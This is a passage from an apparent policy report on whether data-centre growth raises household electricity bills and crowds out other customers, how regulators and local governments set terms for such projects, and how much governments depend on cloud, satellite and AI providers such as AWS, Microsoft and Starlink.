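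The average price of electricity can also fall without helping households. If existing customers pay $140 per MWh for 10 million MWh and a data centre pays $80 per MWh for another 2 million, the average drops to $130, but nobody's bill has gone down. To tell whether households gain, researchers need to look at household rates separately and compare what the data centre pays with the cost of serving it.

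In *Tailored for Scale*, a study commissioned by Amazon, the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (2025) estimated that a typical 100 MW Amazon data centre would pay its utility about $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. Amazon had an interest in the result, which covers only a few utilities, but the study at least shows that a well-designed rate can leave other customers better off.

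In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the state's legislative auditors concluded that data centres were then paying their full share under existing rates. But they also expected that, if growth continued, new power plants and lines would add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion Energy household's bill by 2040, before inflation. Bills can rise in this way even if regulators divide today's costs fairly, because they will have a much larger total to divide later.

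Growth in data centre demand therefore lowers rates most reliably where a utility has spare capacity and where the data centre signs a long contract with a minimum payment. It raises rates where supply is short and all customers buy at one market price. In PJM, both can happen to the same household, whose cost per unit for local wires falls while its capacity charge rises by much more.

### Higher bills, lost access and lost bargaining power

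A household loses access to electricity if its power goes out or it cannot get a connection. A household that pays $356 a year for capacity instead of $32 still has access, but people who say that data centres crowd out other customers sometimes mean only this kind of price increase.

The evidence that other customers lose access to power is weaker than the evidence that their bills rise. In PJM it mostly concerns the risk of blackouts, which are more likely with a reserve of 14.4 per cent than with one of 20 per cent. Pennsylvania's Office of Consumer Advocate (2026) complains that existing customers are paying more for less reliable service. PJM has proposed that new data centres without their own supply could face cuts first in a shortage, which would shift more of the blackout risk to those data centres (Data Center Frontier, *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*).

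Other customers can find it harder to get a grid connection than to pay for electricity. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that some housing developments in west London might wait until the 2030s for electricity, partly because data centres had reserved capacity on the local network. A rebate on electricity bills would not make up for that delay for families who need the homes. Data centres can crowd out other customers in this way even where electricity is cheap, because the shortage is of substations or cables.

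Customers can face higher bills or lose access to electricity without losing bargaining power. A cold winter can raise bills, and a storm can cut off a town, without changing who makes the decisions. A shortage can even strengthen the bargaining position of a county that owns its utility, if several companies are bidding for its last spare capacity.

Most households cannot use scarcity in this way, because their utility must buy capacity for them at whatever price the auction sets. Any bargaining power they have comes from officials who act for them. The price cap shows that these officials can win a great deal, but it is temporary and does not stop PJM from buying too much capacity. Ratepayers are in a weaker position when a utility signs a contract that their advocate cannot read, or when a grid operator commits them to payments until 2043 before any data centre has promised to share the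 cost. Companies and plant owners can then walk away or renegotiate after customers are already committed to paying.

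## Whether regulators and local governments can refuse or set terms

Since 2024, federal regulators, state legislatures and hundreds of local governments have tried to reject data centres or impose conditions on them. They have often won better terms but have rarely stopped a company that was willing to change its plans or build elsewhere.

### The refusal at Susquehanna

The first big test came at Talen's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. An existing agreement let the plant supply 300 MW directly to the data centre campus next door, which Amazon had bought. In June 2024 PJM asked FERC to approve an amendment that would raise this to 480 MW.

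Two large utilities, Exelon and AEP, protested at once. They argued that the data centre would still rely on the grid for backup, and so "uses and benefits from, but does not pay for, the system", according to Energy Central's *FERC dumps PJM data center-nuclear plant co-location plan*. They estimated that this would cost other customers up to $140 million a year. They also warned that plants would leave PJM's capacity market to serve customers like Amazon, and that replacements would take years to build. Both companies had money at stake, because they own power lines, and customers that bypass the lines don't pay for them.

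FERC rejected the amendment in November 2024 by two votes to one, on narrow grounds. PJM's connection agreements follow a standard form, and FERC allows departures only when something about the project makes them necessary. The decision blocked this one contract but did not forbid putting data centres beside reactors. Talen's subsidiary asked FERC to reconsider, arguing that FERC had applied a new and stricter test. FERC reached the same result in April 2025, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Again Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2025).

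Two months later Amazon and Talen announced the revised deal, which did not need FERC's approval. It covers about four times as much power as the rejected amendment would have allowed. Pendleton and Schuessler point out that Meta's purchase of clean-energy credits from the Clinton reactor also needed no approval from state or federal regulators, because the electricity still goes where it did before. A company with several possible contracts can often choose one that regulators have no power to refuse.

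### Terms for data centres beside power plants

The refusal left other developers without clear rules. By late 2024, companies had asked PJM to study nearly 8.5 GW of demand from large customers beside power plants, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*. FERC opened a review in February 2025. In December it found PJM's rules "unjust and unreasonable", a finding it must legally make before it can order a grid operator to replace its rules.

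FERC was trying to get data centres connected to the grid. Its chairman, Laura Swett, said clearer rules would "help release the bottleneck of large load investments" (FERC). FERC ordered PJM to create three new transmission services alongside the existing one, so that a data centre with its own power plant could pay for less of the grid if it agreed to use less of it.

| Service | What the customer reserves | When PJM can cut it |
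|---|---|---|
| Network service (existing) | Its full demand | In the same emergencies as other firm customers |
| Interim network service | Its full demand, until grid upgrades are ready | Before firm customers |
| Firm contract demand | An agreed part of its demand | In the same emergencies as other firm customers |
| Non-firm contract demand | Any amount, including none | Before firm customers |

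Mondaq's *FERC Orders PJM to Revise Tariff to Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* gives the example of a 1,000 MW data centre beside 900 MW of generation. The data centre could reserve 100 MW of firm service, and PJM would not have to plan lines or buy capacity for the rest. But if the plant broke down, the data centre would have to cut its demand by 900 MW almost immediately. Otherwise, the grid would have to supply the missing 900 MW, about the output of a large reactor.

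Much of the later argument was about how to enforce that promise. FERC settled many of the details in its June 2026 *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026). National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) explains the main terms. Customers must install equipment that physically limits how much power they draw, because FERC doubted that fines alone would work. Anyone who draws more than they reserved pays a penalty at twice the firm rate, which goes to the customers who stayed within their limits. A customer that chooses firm contract demand cannot switch to non-firm for five years, because PJM will already have bought capacity for that customer.

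On other points FERC sided with the companies against PJM. PJM wanted to end a customer's service the first time it failed to cut its demand, but FERC allowed one failure before termination. PJM also wanted to require customers to reserve enough service to cover their entire demand, but FERC said they could reserve as little as they liked. FERC also said that non-firm service should generally cost less than firm service.

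FERC also closed most of an older loophole. A PJM customer with its own generator could subtract all of the generator's output from its demand before PJM calculated its transmission charges. A site with 300 MW of demand and a 300 MW generator could therefore be charged as if it needed nothing from the grid. Under the new rule it can subtract only 50 MW, so on ordinary network service it would pay as a 250 MW customer. Generators with a contract in place by 18 December 2025 keep the old treatment.

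These terms address the complaint that data centres beside power plants use the wires for free, but not Exelon and AEP's other complaint, about supply. When an existing reactor starts serving the data centre next door, other customers lose its output, even if the data centre pays its fair share for the wires. FERC's commissioners said that co-location could not solve PJM's shortage of capacity.

The new services may also start too late for many projects. A large data centre takes only 12 to 18 months to build, and PJM proposed to start the services in June 2029. FERC urged it to consider an earlier date.

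### The national rule that FERC declined to write

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take over from the states in regulating how large loads connect to the grid, and to set standard national rules. He wanted the necessary studies to take as little as 60 days for data centres that agreed to cut their demand at busy times, and he wanted large customers to pay for all the grid upgrades they required.

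The companies disagreed about how large the federal role should be. Latitude Media reports that OpenAI wanted a "national interest" designation that would give the biggest projects a faster federal process. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main lobbying group, urged FERC to respect "the historic balance of federal and state roles". Companies that already had good terms from state-regulated utilities may have feared that a federal takeover would disrupt those terms.

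On 18 June 2026 FERC's five commissioners voted unanimously not to claim the new authority. They instead ordered six grid operators, including PJM, to defend their rules for large loads or propose better ones. The operators had to address how quickly they study requests, who pays for upgrades, and what happens to customers willing to be flexible. FERC wanted data centres to sign agreements to pay for the equipment built for them, even if the data centres never opened. It left it to the states to prevent costs from shifting among retail customers.

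The orders impose nothing on utilities outside the six regions, which leaves out most of the Southeast (Linklaters, 2026). They also do not cover the main Texas grid. But FERC left open the possibility of stronger action. Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed, and added, "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, described the operators as on a "short leash".

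FERC moved the deadline from August to November, and all six operators then proposed changes. PJM offered to study new power plants and new large customers together in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand and on making costs visible (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

Gayed (2026) gives more of the terms in an investor newsletter article, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, would charge a non-refundable application fee of $250,000. That is tiny compared with the roughly $14 billion cost of a 1,000 MW data centre, but it might discourage a speculator from filing the same request in ten places. MISO would also make customers pay for upgrades even if they never built the site, which is a far bigger commitment.

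SPP, the grid operator for the central plains, would limit how much its other customers contribute to upgrades for a large load to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. If a 1,000 MW data centre needed $300 million of new lines, the other customers would pay at most $25 million and the data centre at least $275 million.

Four operators also named a wholesale price at which they would automatically cut power to large customers on non-firm service: $25 per megawatt-hour in SPP, $100 in MISO, $200 in New York and $250 in New England. Power often costs more than $25, so a data centre on non-firm service in SPP could expect frequent cuts, while one in New England would lose power only when supply was tight. PJM would require customers on its faster services to cut their use within five minutes of an order. It would suspend a customer for 120 days after one failure and remove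 it from the service after a second.

These filings are proposals that FERC has yet to rule on, so Gayed's view that they settle who will pay for the AI build-out is premature. FERC normally has 60 days, which would put its decisions in January 2027. Still, no operator defended its old rules, and FERC got six sets of tougher financial terms without writing a national rule that companies or states could have delayed in court.

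### Who may switch off a data centre

PJM had already tried something stronger. Its board announced a plan in July 2026, and PJM filed it with FERC in August. From June 2027, new data centres of 50 MW or more that did not bring their own new generation would be the first to lose power in a shortage. Starting with the auction for 2029/30, PJM would also stop buying capacity for these customers. That would have kept much of the cost of their demand out of everyone else's bills.

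Curtailment under PJM's plan was mandatory, unlike the non-firm services, which a company chooses to get a quicker or cheaper connection. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October because it found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Data centres are mostly retail customers, and under federal law the states regulate retail service. FERC objected that PJM's rules would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (quoted by Gayed (2026), in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*). It accepted only the 50 MW definition of a large load and a register of such customers.

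PJM's market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could turn away large loads it lacked the capacity to serve. FERC dismissed the complaint as inadequate, though it called the issues "very important" (RTO Insider).

According to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), the October decision left the question largely to the states. This weakens the public's position because PJM covers so many states. If Virginia alone required its data centres to cut their power use first, customers in Ohio and New Jersey would share the benefit of lower demand, while Virginia would bear the whole risk of losing the next project. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for the others. The federal regulator says it cannot act for all of them, and PJM, which could have done so, is not allowed to.

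### Texas and the minimum-payment tariffs

Texas does not have this problem, because most of its grid is outside FERC's authority and the legislature can set rules for wholesale and retail customers together. It did so in June 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which applies to new customers of 75 MW or more.

The law makes developers pay at least $100,000 for a study of their request, show that they control the site, and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in Texas. Large customers that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid operator, ERCOT, cut them off in an emergency before it cuts off homes. ERCOT can also order them to run their backup generators. If a data centre wants to take power directly from an existing plant, the state's utility commission has 180 days to approve the arrangement, refuse it or attach conditions. Texas therefore has a clear way to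 decide cases like Susquehanna. It also has a power to switch off data centres, which FERC would not let PJM write into its own rules.

These rules, including the mandatory shut-off, do not seem to have driven developers away. By late 2025 ERCOT had requests for more than 200 GW of large loads, although many of those projects will never be built. In June 2026 the commission approved a process called "Batch Zero", in which ERCOT studies eligible requests together and divides up the available capacity, instead of taking them one at a time. Linklaters expects the next batch to open in the summer of 2027. Texas's experience doesn't prove that strict rules are harmless, because cheap land and fast construction also attract companies there.

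Other states have set financial terms. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved a tariff for AEP Ohio under which a new data centre above 25 MW must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity it reserves, for up to 12 years. A data centre that reserved 100 MW and used only 40 MW would pay as if it had used 85 MW. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had opposed the plan. Requests to the utility then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that more than half of the requested capacity was for projects whose developers were not sure enough of them to commit to paying. Virginia followed in November 2025 with 14-year contracts and minimum payments for Dominion's largest customers.

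A minimum payment corrects the weakness that AI Now described in short contracts, because the company loses money if it leaves. But the payment protects customers only from the cost of equipment that the utility built for a data centre, not from the price of capacity in a shared auction, which has cost PJM's ratepayers more than such equipment has.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The White House tried to deal with the same problem by agreement. On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to "build, bring or buy" the new generation their data centres need, to cover the full cost of the grid upgrades those centres require, and to pay for that supply whether or not they use it. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to offer their backup generators to the grid in emergencies.

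If the companies did all this, most of the complaints about household bills would be much weaker. But the pledge is voluntary and sets no penalty, and no agency is responsible for checking compliance. The central promise is also hard to test. Suppose a company buys 500 MW from an old reactor and pays for 100 MW of new output. It could claim to have brought new supply, and a critic could reply that it had taken 400 MW from everyone else. Bowring also warned that PJM's current rules may prevent even a willing company from complying.

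The pledge could still help state officials, because a company that has publicly promised to pay for unused power will find it awkward to tell a commission that a minimum payment is unreasonable. But the Ohio tariff protects ratepayers better than the pledge does, because the utility can bill companies under it and the commission can enforce it.

### Utilities that kept the companies waiting

The companies also have complaints, which count against the idea that they can dictate terms. In March 2023, AEP Ohio stopped signing contracts with new data centres in central Ohio because it lacked the transmission lines to serve them. Some of the world's richest companies then had to wait more than two years, until the new tariff took effect.

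In late 2025 Amazon complained to Oregon's utility commission about PacifiCorp, a utility that serves part of the state. Amazon alleged that PacifiCorp had supplied too little power to one of Amazon's data centre campuses and none to a second, and had refused to complete its usual contracts for two more. Amazon could not switch to a competitor, so it had to ask a regulator for help, much as a household would.

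These disputes are examples of bilateral monopoly. In a shortage, a utility that can make Amazon wait has bargaining power, but it may use that power to earn a return on new equipment. Its other customers benefit only if a commission ensures that they do.

### Lobbying and elections

Companies that dislike the terms can try to replace the people or change the laws that set them. The FERC proceeding drew more than 3,500 pages of comments, and neither OpenAI nor the energy secretary got the expedited federal process they wanted. The industry won in Virginia's legislature in 2025 but lost in Oregon's.

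Much larger sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The AI developer Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. Both groups are mainly concerned with laws on AI models, so their spending is weak evidence of who wins disputes over substations.

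Electricity bills have had a clearer effect on voters. In November 2025, two Democrats defeated Republican incumbents on Georgia's utility commission by wide margins after a campaign about rising bills. A year later, Democrats took both houses of Congress. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures, but the industry's campaign groups did poorly. The industry's money has not protected it at the polls from anger about electricity prices, though it may still buy influence between elections, when fewer people are watching.

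Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, sees a widening gap between what local voters want and federal policy. On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed a law that speeds up federal permits for infrastructure. Hunter explains that it will help power plants more than data centres, because data centres usually need no federal permit. States and local governments still make most decisions about where to build data centres, though a state can take that power from its counties, as West Virginia has.

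### Whether local refusals stop projects or move them

Local governments have used this authority far more in 2026 than before. By early November, more than 300 local moratoria, or temporary bans, were in force across 45 states, according to figures Hunter reports from a research group affiliated with the University of Virginia. The group counted 73 new ones in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, more than in the first five months of the year combined. The pace slowed to 28 in September. The most common length is one year.

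Another count, in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026), reached more than 300 by the end of June, but it included permanent bans and went back to 2023. Permanent bans are rarer than temporary ones. *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026) reports that Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban in September. State governments have been more cautious than local ones, and *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and legislators hesitant to copy New York's statewide pause.

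Local bans have had little effect on data center construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 GW, about 6 per cent of the 38 GW that developers expect to bring online in 2027. The Regulatory Review counts every form of local opposition, including lawsuits and refused permits, and reports $156 billion in blocked or delayed projects in 2025, which would amount to about 11 GW at $1.4 billion per 100 MW.

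Moratoria delay so little partly because many places adopt them before anyone has proposed a data centre. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida doing this to gain time to write rules on land, water and electricity. Such a moratorium can be sensible even if it stops no project. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) also finds that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while about two thirds of new facilities are going to rural ones. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships, so 300 moratoria cover fewer than 1 per cent of them. Far fewer than 39,000 of them have spare power, so each refusal matters more than the percentage suggests, but developers still have plenty of places to try.

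In individual cases, developers have moved projects more often than they have abandoned them. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the same part of the state. The village avoided the data centre, but the region's electricity system gained little, since a data centre a few miles away would draw on the same power plants.

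In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue, mainly because of worries about water and power. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and changed the design to cool the buildings with air instead of the city's water. In December the state's utility commission approved the project's electricity contract. The council's refusal protected the city's water but ended its chance to negotiate over anything else.

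A county may do better by keeping the right to decide each case. Urbano reports that Prince William County in Virginia is moving to end "by-right" development, which lets a data centre that fits the zoning rules go ahead without a vote. If the change goes through, every developer there will need the county's approval, and the county can demand quieter equipment, a different site or more money as a condition. It still could not decide who pays for a new transmission line or stop PJM from buying too much capacity.

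## Whether essential services depend on the same companies

A county that bargains with Amazon over a new data centre may also keep its tax records on Amazon's servers. Several of the companies that want electricity from the public also provide cloud computing, satellite communications or AI systems that governments use every day, and they could withhold these services. Providers have cut off or limited such services in a few known cases, though none involved a dispute over a data centre's power supply.

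### When dependence becomes leverage

A provider has leverage if the customer cannot do without the service, would need a long time to replace it, and believes the provider might withdraw it. An army may need its satellite link every minute, but the supplier would have little leverage if the army could switch to another network the same afternoon.

Suppose a health service loses £2 million for every day without its records system. If it needs 300 days to move to another provider, a cut-off would cost it £600 million. If it keeps a working copy elsewhere that can take over in three days, the cost would fall to £6 million. In the bargaining model, the copy raises the public's outside option, dP, even if nobody uses it.

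A provider that withdraws a service also loses revenue and trust. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), now earns revenue at a rate of $184 billion a year, so it could easily afford to lose an agency that pays $18 million. But other governments would notice, and some would start looking for another provider.

An accidental failure can show that customers need a service and cannot quickly replace it, but it is not evidence that the provider would withhold it on purpose.

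### Cloud computing and the outage of October 2025

Amazon had 26 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined share was 61 per cent, down from 63 per cent a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025).

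Global market shares understate how much a single agency depends on its provider, though. An agency usually runs a given system on one company's cloud, and moving the system to another cloud can mean rewriting software that relies on the first company's own databases.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the failure of one such database. The disruption began in Northern Virginia at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS uses an automated system to keep the internet addresses of its DynamoDB database up to date, and several copies of the same program apply the updates. One copy ran unusually slowly and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the database with no address. The software could not repair this, so engineers had to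 fix it by hand.

AWS engineers restored the database's addresses in under three hours, but by then the fault had spread. The system that manages AWS's physical servers depended on the database, and when the database came back, the backlog overwhelmed it. AWS had no established procedure for that situation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that the messaging service Signal stopped working and that Slack, Zoom and thousands of other websites and apps had problems. In Britain, people had trouble reaching the tax authority's online services.

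Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between a common weakness, which makes several services fail under the same conditions, and a disruption that spreads from one service to the next. The AWS outage involved both. The fault spread from the database to the servers and then to the system that distributes traffic among them, while unrelated customers' services failed together because they all used the same region.

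Customers who kept copies of their databases in other AWS regions could still use those copies. A second region helps protect against accidents, but it would not help if Amazon decided to stop serving the customer, because Amazon runs both regions. To guard against that, a customer needs a second provider, which costs more, and few agencies have one for every system.

### Shared AI models

AI models are becoming another shared dependency. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, which they call a source of "single points of failure". A fault in one model can affect every application built on it. Switching models may not help, because separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and can share the same weakness. A model already in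 use is also hard to fix without disrupting the services that rely on it.

By late 2025 three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the market for language models that businesses connect to their own software, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). The top three cloud computing companies have a much smaller share of their market. But a business can often switch its software to a rival's model in days or weeks, whereas moving a large database may take a year. Each model company's leverage is therefore probably smaller than its market share suggests, at least while several companies offer models of similar quality.

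Providers' own use of AI may make accidents more likely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a series of failures in Amazon's online shop in March 2026, after the company made its AI coding agent mandatory for most engineers. Internal documents tied the failures to changes made with AI, but Amazon disputed that its AI tools were at fault.

*Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (2026) points out that Europe expects public climate services to work as safety-critical infrastructure, while the models, chips and cloud hosting for their next generation belong mostly to a few private companies from outside Europe. A forecasting office that loses its AI model during a flood cannot wait for a new procurement round, but it can keep its older forecasting model running if it still has the staff and computers.

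### A prosecutor's email and an Israeli army unit

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), over the court's actions against the United States and Israel. In May the Associated Press, citing members of the court's staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*).

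Microsoft disputes the usual reading of the case. Its president, Brad Smith, said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that the company stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected. This is compatible with Khan losing the account, since Microsoft could have kept serving the court while one of its members was cut off.

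It is less clear who made the decision. Hugh Milward, a senior Microsoft director, told a British parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the court, "not Microsoft", had chosen to turn off the email. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later asked to have the record changed. Whoever closed the account, the pressure came from Washington. The court has since said it will replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative developed in Germany.

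Microsoft did openly withhold services from one state, Israel, without an order from its own government. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, and in September Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

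The decision does not seem to have given Microsoft much power over Israel. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre and planned to use Amazon's cloud. The unit kept the service because it could switch quickly to a competitor.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Customers have fewer alternatives in satellite communications. SpaceX's Starlink has thousands more satellites than any competing network, and Ukraine's army has relied on it since Russia's 2022 invasion. Lunić (2026) argues in *Who Holds the Switch?* that private companies, led by Starlink, have upended governments' control of their own military communications.

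The best-known example is from September 2022, when Ukraine was trying to retake the Kherson region. In a Reuters investigation carried by Deccan Herald as *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025), three people familiar with the order said Elon Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage there. Surveillance drones lost their connections and artillery units had trouble aiming. A Ukrainian official told Reuters that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, though Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* notes that Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*.

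The US government does not appear to have asked for the shutdown. Daily Asian Age (2025) reports that it surprised American military and foreign policy officials, who had worked to secure the service for Ukraine. Musk has also acknowledged refusing a Ukrainian request that year to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. That refusal is firmer evidence than the Kherson report because Musk does not dispute it.

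In March 2025 Elon Musk wrote of Starlink that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off". He then promised never to do so, but Ukraine had no way to enforce that promise.

### The Starshield limit of October 2026

The strongest recent case concerns Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments and armed forces. Ukraine relies on both Starshield and Starlink (CBS News, *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*).

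On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian military terminals began losing their connection whenever they moved fast. By 15 October, service was back at speeds of up to 160 km/h, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). That was still too slow for the crews who hunt Russia's Shahed attack drones. A Shahed cruises at about 185 km/h, so an interceptor that slows down to keep its connection cannot catch it. President Zelenskyy was still complaining about the limit on 17 October, according to Stanciuc's *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (2026).

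Musk, the White House and the press gave different explanations:

- Musk said on 14 October that the US government controlled the speeds, as Jewett (2026), in *Musk Says U.S. Government is in Control of Starlink Speeds*, reported.
- Reuters traced the order to the White House, citing two US officials and one Western official. Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, wrote that report.
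- The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction". A senior official denied that Trump had personally asked for it.
- The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had personally ordered the slowdown, and CBS News that Musk had decided on it after talking to administration officials. The newsletter writer General Azmundus (2026), in *Who Controls the Switch When National Security Depends on a Private Company?*, sets these accounts beside the Reuters one.

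A malfunction seems unlikely, since service came back with a fixed speed limit. The other accounts differ mainly on how much Musk decided and how much the government did. At the time, American officials were reportedly pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries and threatening to withhold intelligence about missile launches. Stopping those attacks was a foreign policy aim that SpaceX had no obvious commercial reason to share. This makes some government involvement more plausible, but Musk may still have agreed with the policy or gone further than officials wanted.

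Whether the White House gave the order made little difference to the result for Ukraine, but it matters a great deal for the balance between companies and states, because such an order would mean that a government was using a company's service as leverage over another country. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, announced an investigation into the Pentagon's role, which may eventually settle the question.

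The limit also hurt the supplier's side. Tucker (2026), in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say*, quotes a complaint from among America's allies: "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it." Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, report that by December Ukraine was finding ways around the limits and NATO members wanted their own systems. Using this kind of leverage gives customers a reason to escape it. But a satellite network takes years to build, and these countries will mostly have to accept the risk until they have one.

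### What changed when SpaceX absorbed xAI

In 2022 SpaceX was not an AI company. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and led both firms, but they had separate shareholders and contracts. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so one company now owns Starlink, the Grok models and xAI's data centres, including their disputed gas turbines in Memphis. It also has 3 per cent of the world cloud market, the sixth-largest share.

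The merger made it easier to use one business to benefit another. While the companies were separate, SpaceX's directors would have struggled to justify to their shareholders losing a Starlink customer to win something for xAI. Now the same shareholders bear the loss and receive the gain. Starlink's income can also help pay for data centres. And an official who wants to fine the AI business has to consider that the same company carries military communications.

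The change may be smaller than this suggests, because Musk already ran both companies and could have made such connections informally. The dispute over the Starshield limit is the first major one involving the satellite service since the merger, and no published account links it to xAI's interests.

### Designating data centres as critical infrastructure

Governments can respond to this dependence by giving data centres special status. In September 2024 the United Kingdom added them to its list of critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. The government promised a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and better coordination with emergency services after an attack or a breakdown.

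The designation mainly offers protection, while duties come from other legislation, such as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to make larger data centres manage security risks and report serious incidents. Financial regulators have a separate regime for "critical third parties", meaning suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Once the Treasury designates a supplier, regulators can set rules for it directly, instead of relying on each bank to negotiate its own safeguards. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) expects major cloud and AI providers to be designated. It explains that a bank can plan for its own supplier's failure but cannot manage the risk alone, because it cannot see how many other banks would fail at the same moment.

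Priority in an emergency bears most directly on energy. Britain has a separate scheme for deciding which sites keep their electricity during planned power cuts. Critical status does not automatically include a data centre in that scheme, but it gives the operator a good argument for inclusion. Texas, by contrast, requires large new data centres to lose power before homes do.

Both policies can be reasonable, because data centres do very different things. One that holds hospital records should probably keep its power, while one training a new chatbot can wait. A designation that covers the whole industry gives both the same status, and developers may cite it when a local council objects to a new site. Governments would avoid this by giving priority to particular services and requiring companies to show which buildings run them.

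### Holding energy contracts and essential services together

In the simple bargaining model, combining two negotiations changes nothing, although one would expect a company with both kinds of business to have more leverage than either would give it alone.

In the earlier deal over a data centre, the firm gets 75 and the public 25. Suppose the two sides also negotiate a cloud contract worth 50, with outside options of 10 for the firm and 0 for the public. Each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus of 40, so the firm gets 30 and the public 20. Negotiated separately, the two deals give the firm 105 and the public 45. If the two sides negotiate both deals together, the total value is 150, the outside options are 70 and 10, and the surplus is 70, so the firm still gets 105 and the public 45.

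The combination matters only if losing both deals is worse than the sum of the two losses. Suppose a government that lost its cloud services during a power dispute would suffer an extra loss of 20, because it needs the computers to manage the crisis. Its outside option would fall from 10 to −10, and the firm would get 115 and the public 35. But the firm may suffer an extra loss too, for instance if other governments cancel their contracts. If that loss were also 20, the split would return to 105 for the firm and 45 for the public.

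No public evidence shows that a company has used an essential service as leverage to get better terms on energy. Amazon was already a major cloud supplier to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies when FERC rejected its original arrangement at Susquehanna, and nobody has reported that it threatened to withhold those services. FERC's commissioners do not buy the government's cloud computing, so such a threat would have had to reach them through another part of the government. This division of authority makes it hard for anyone to bargain for the whole public, but it also makes it harder for a company to link one dispute to another.

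Companies can also get good terms without running essential services. Meta had no cloud business when it won its tax exemption in Louisiana. A better test would compare the power contracts of companies that supply governments with those of companies that do not, for similar data centres in the same state. That is not possible for now because the contracts are confidential. An official might also make concessions out of an unspoken fear of losing a service, and that motive would leave no record.

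### What a home government can compel

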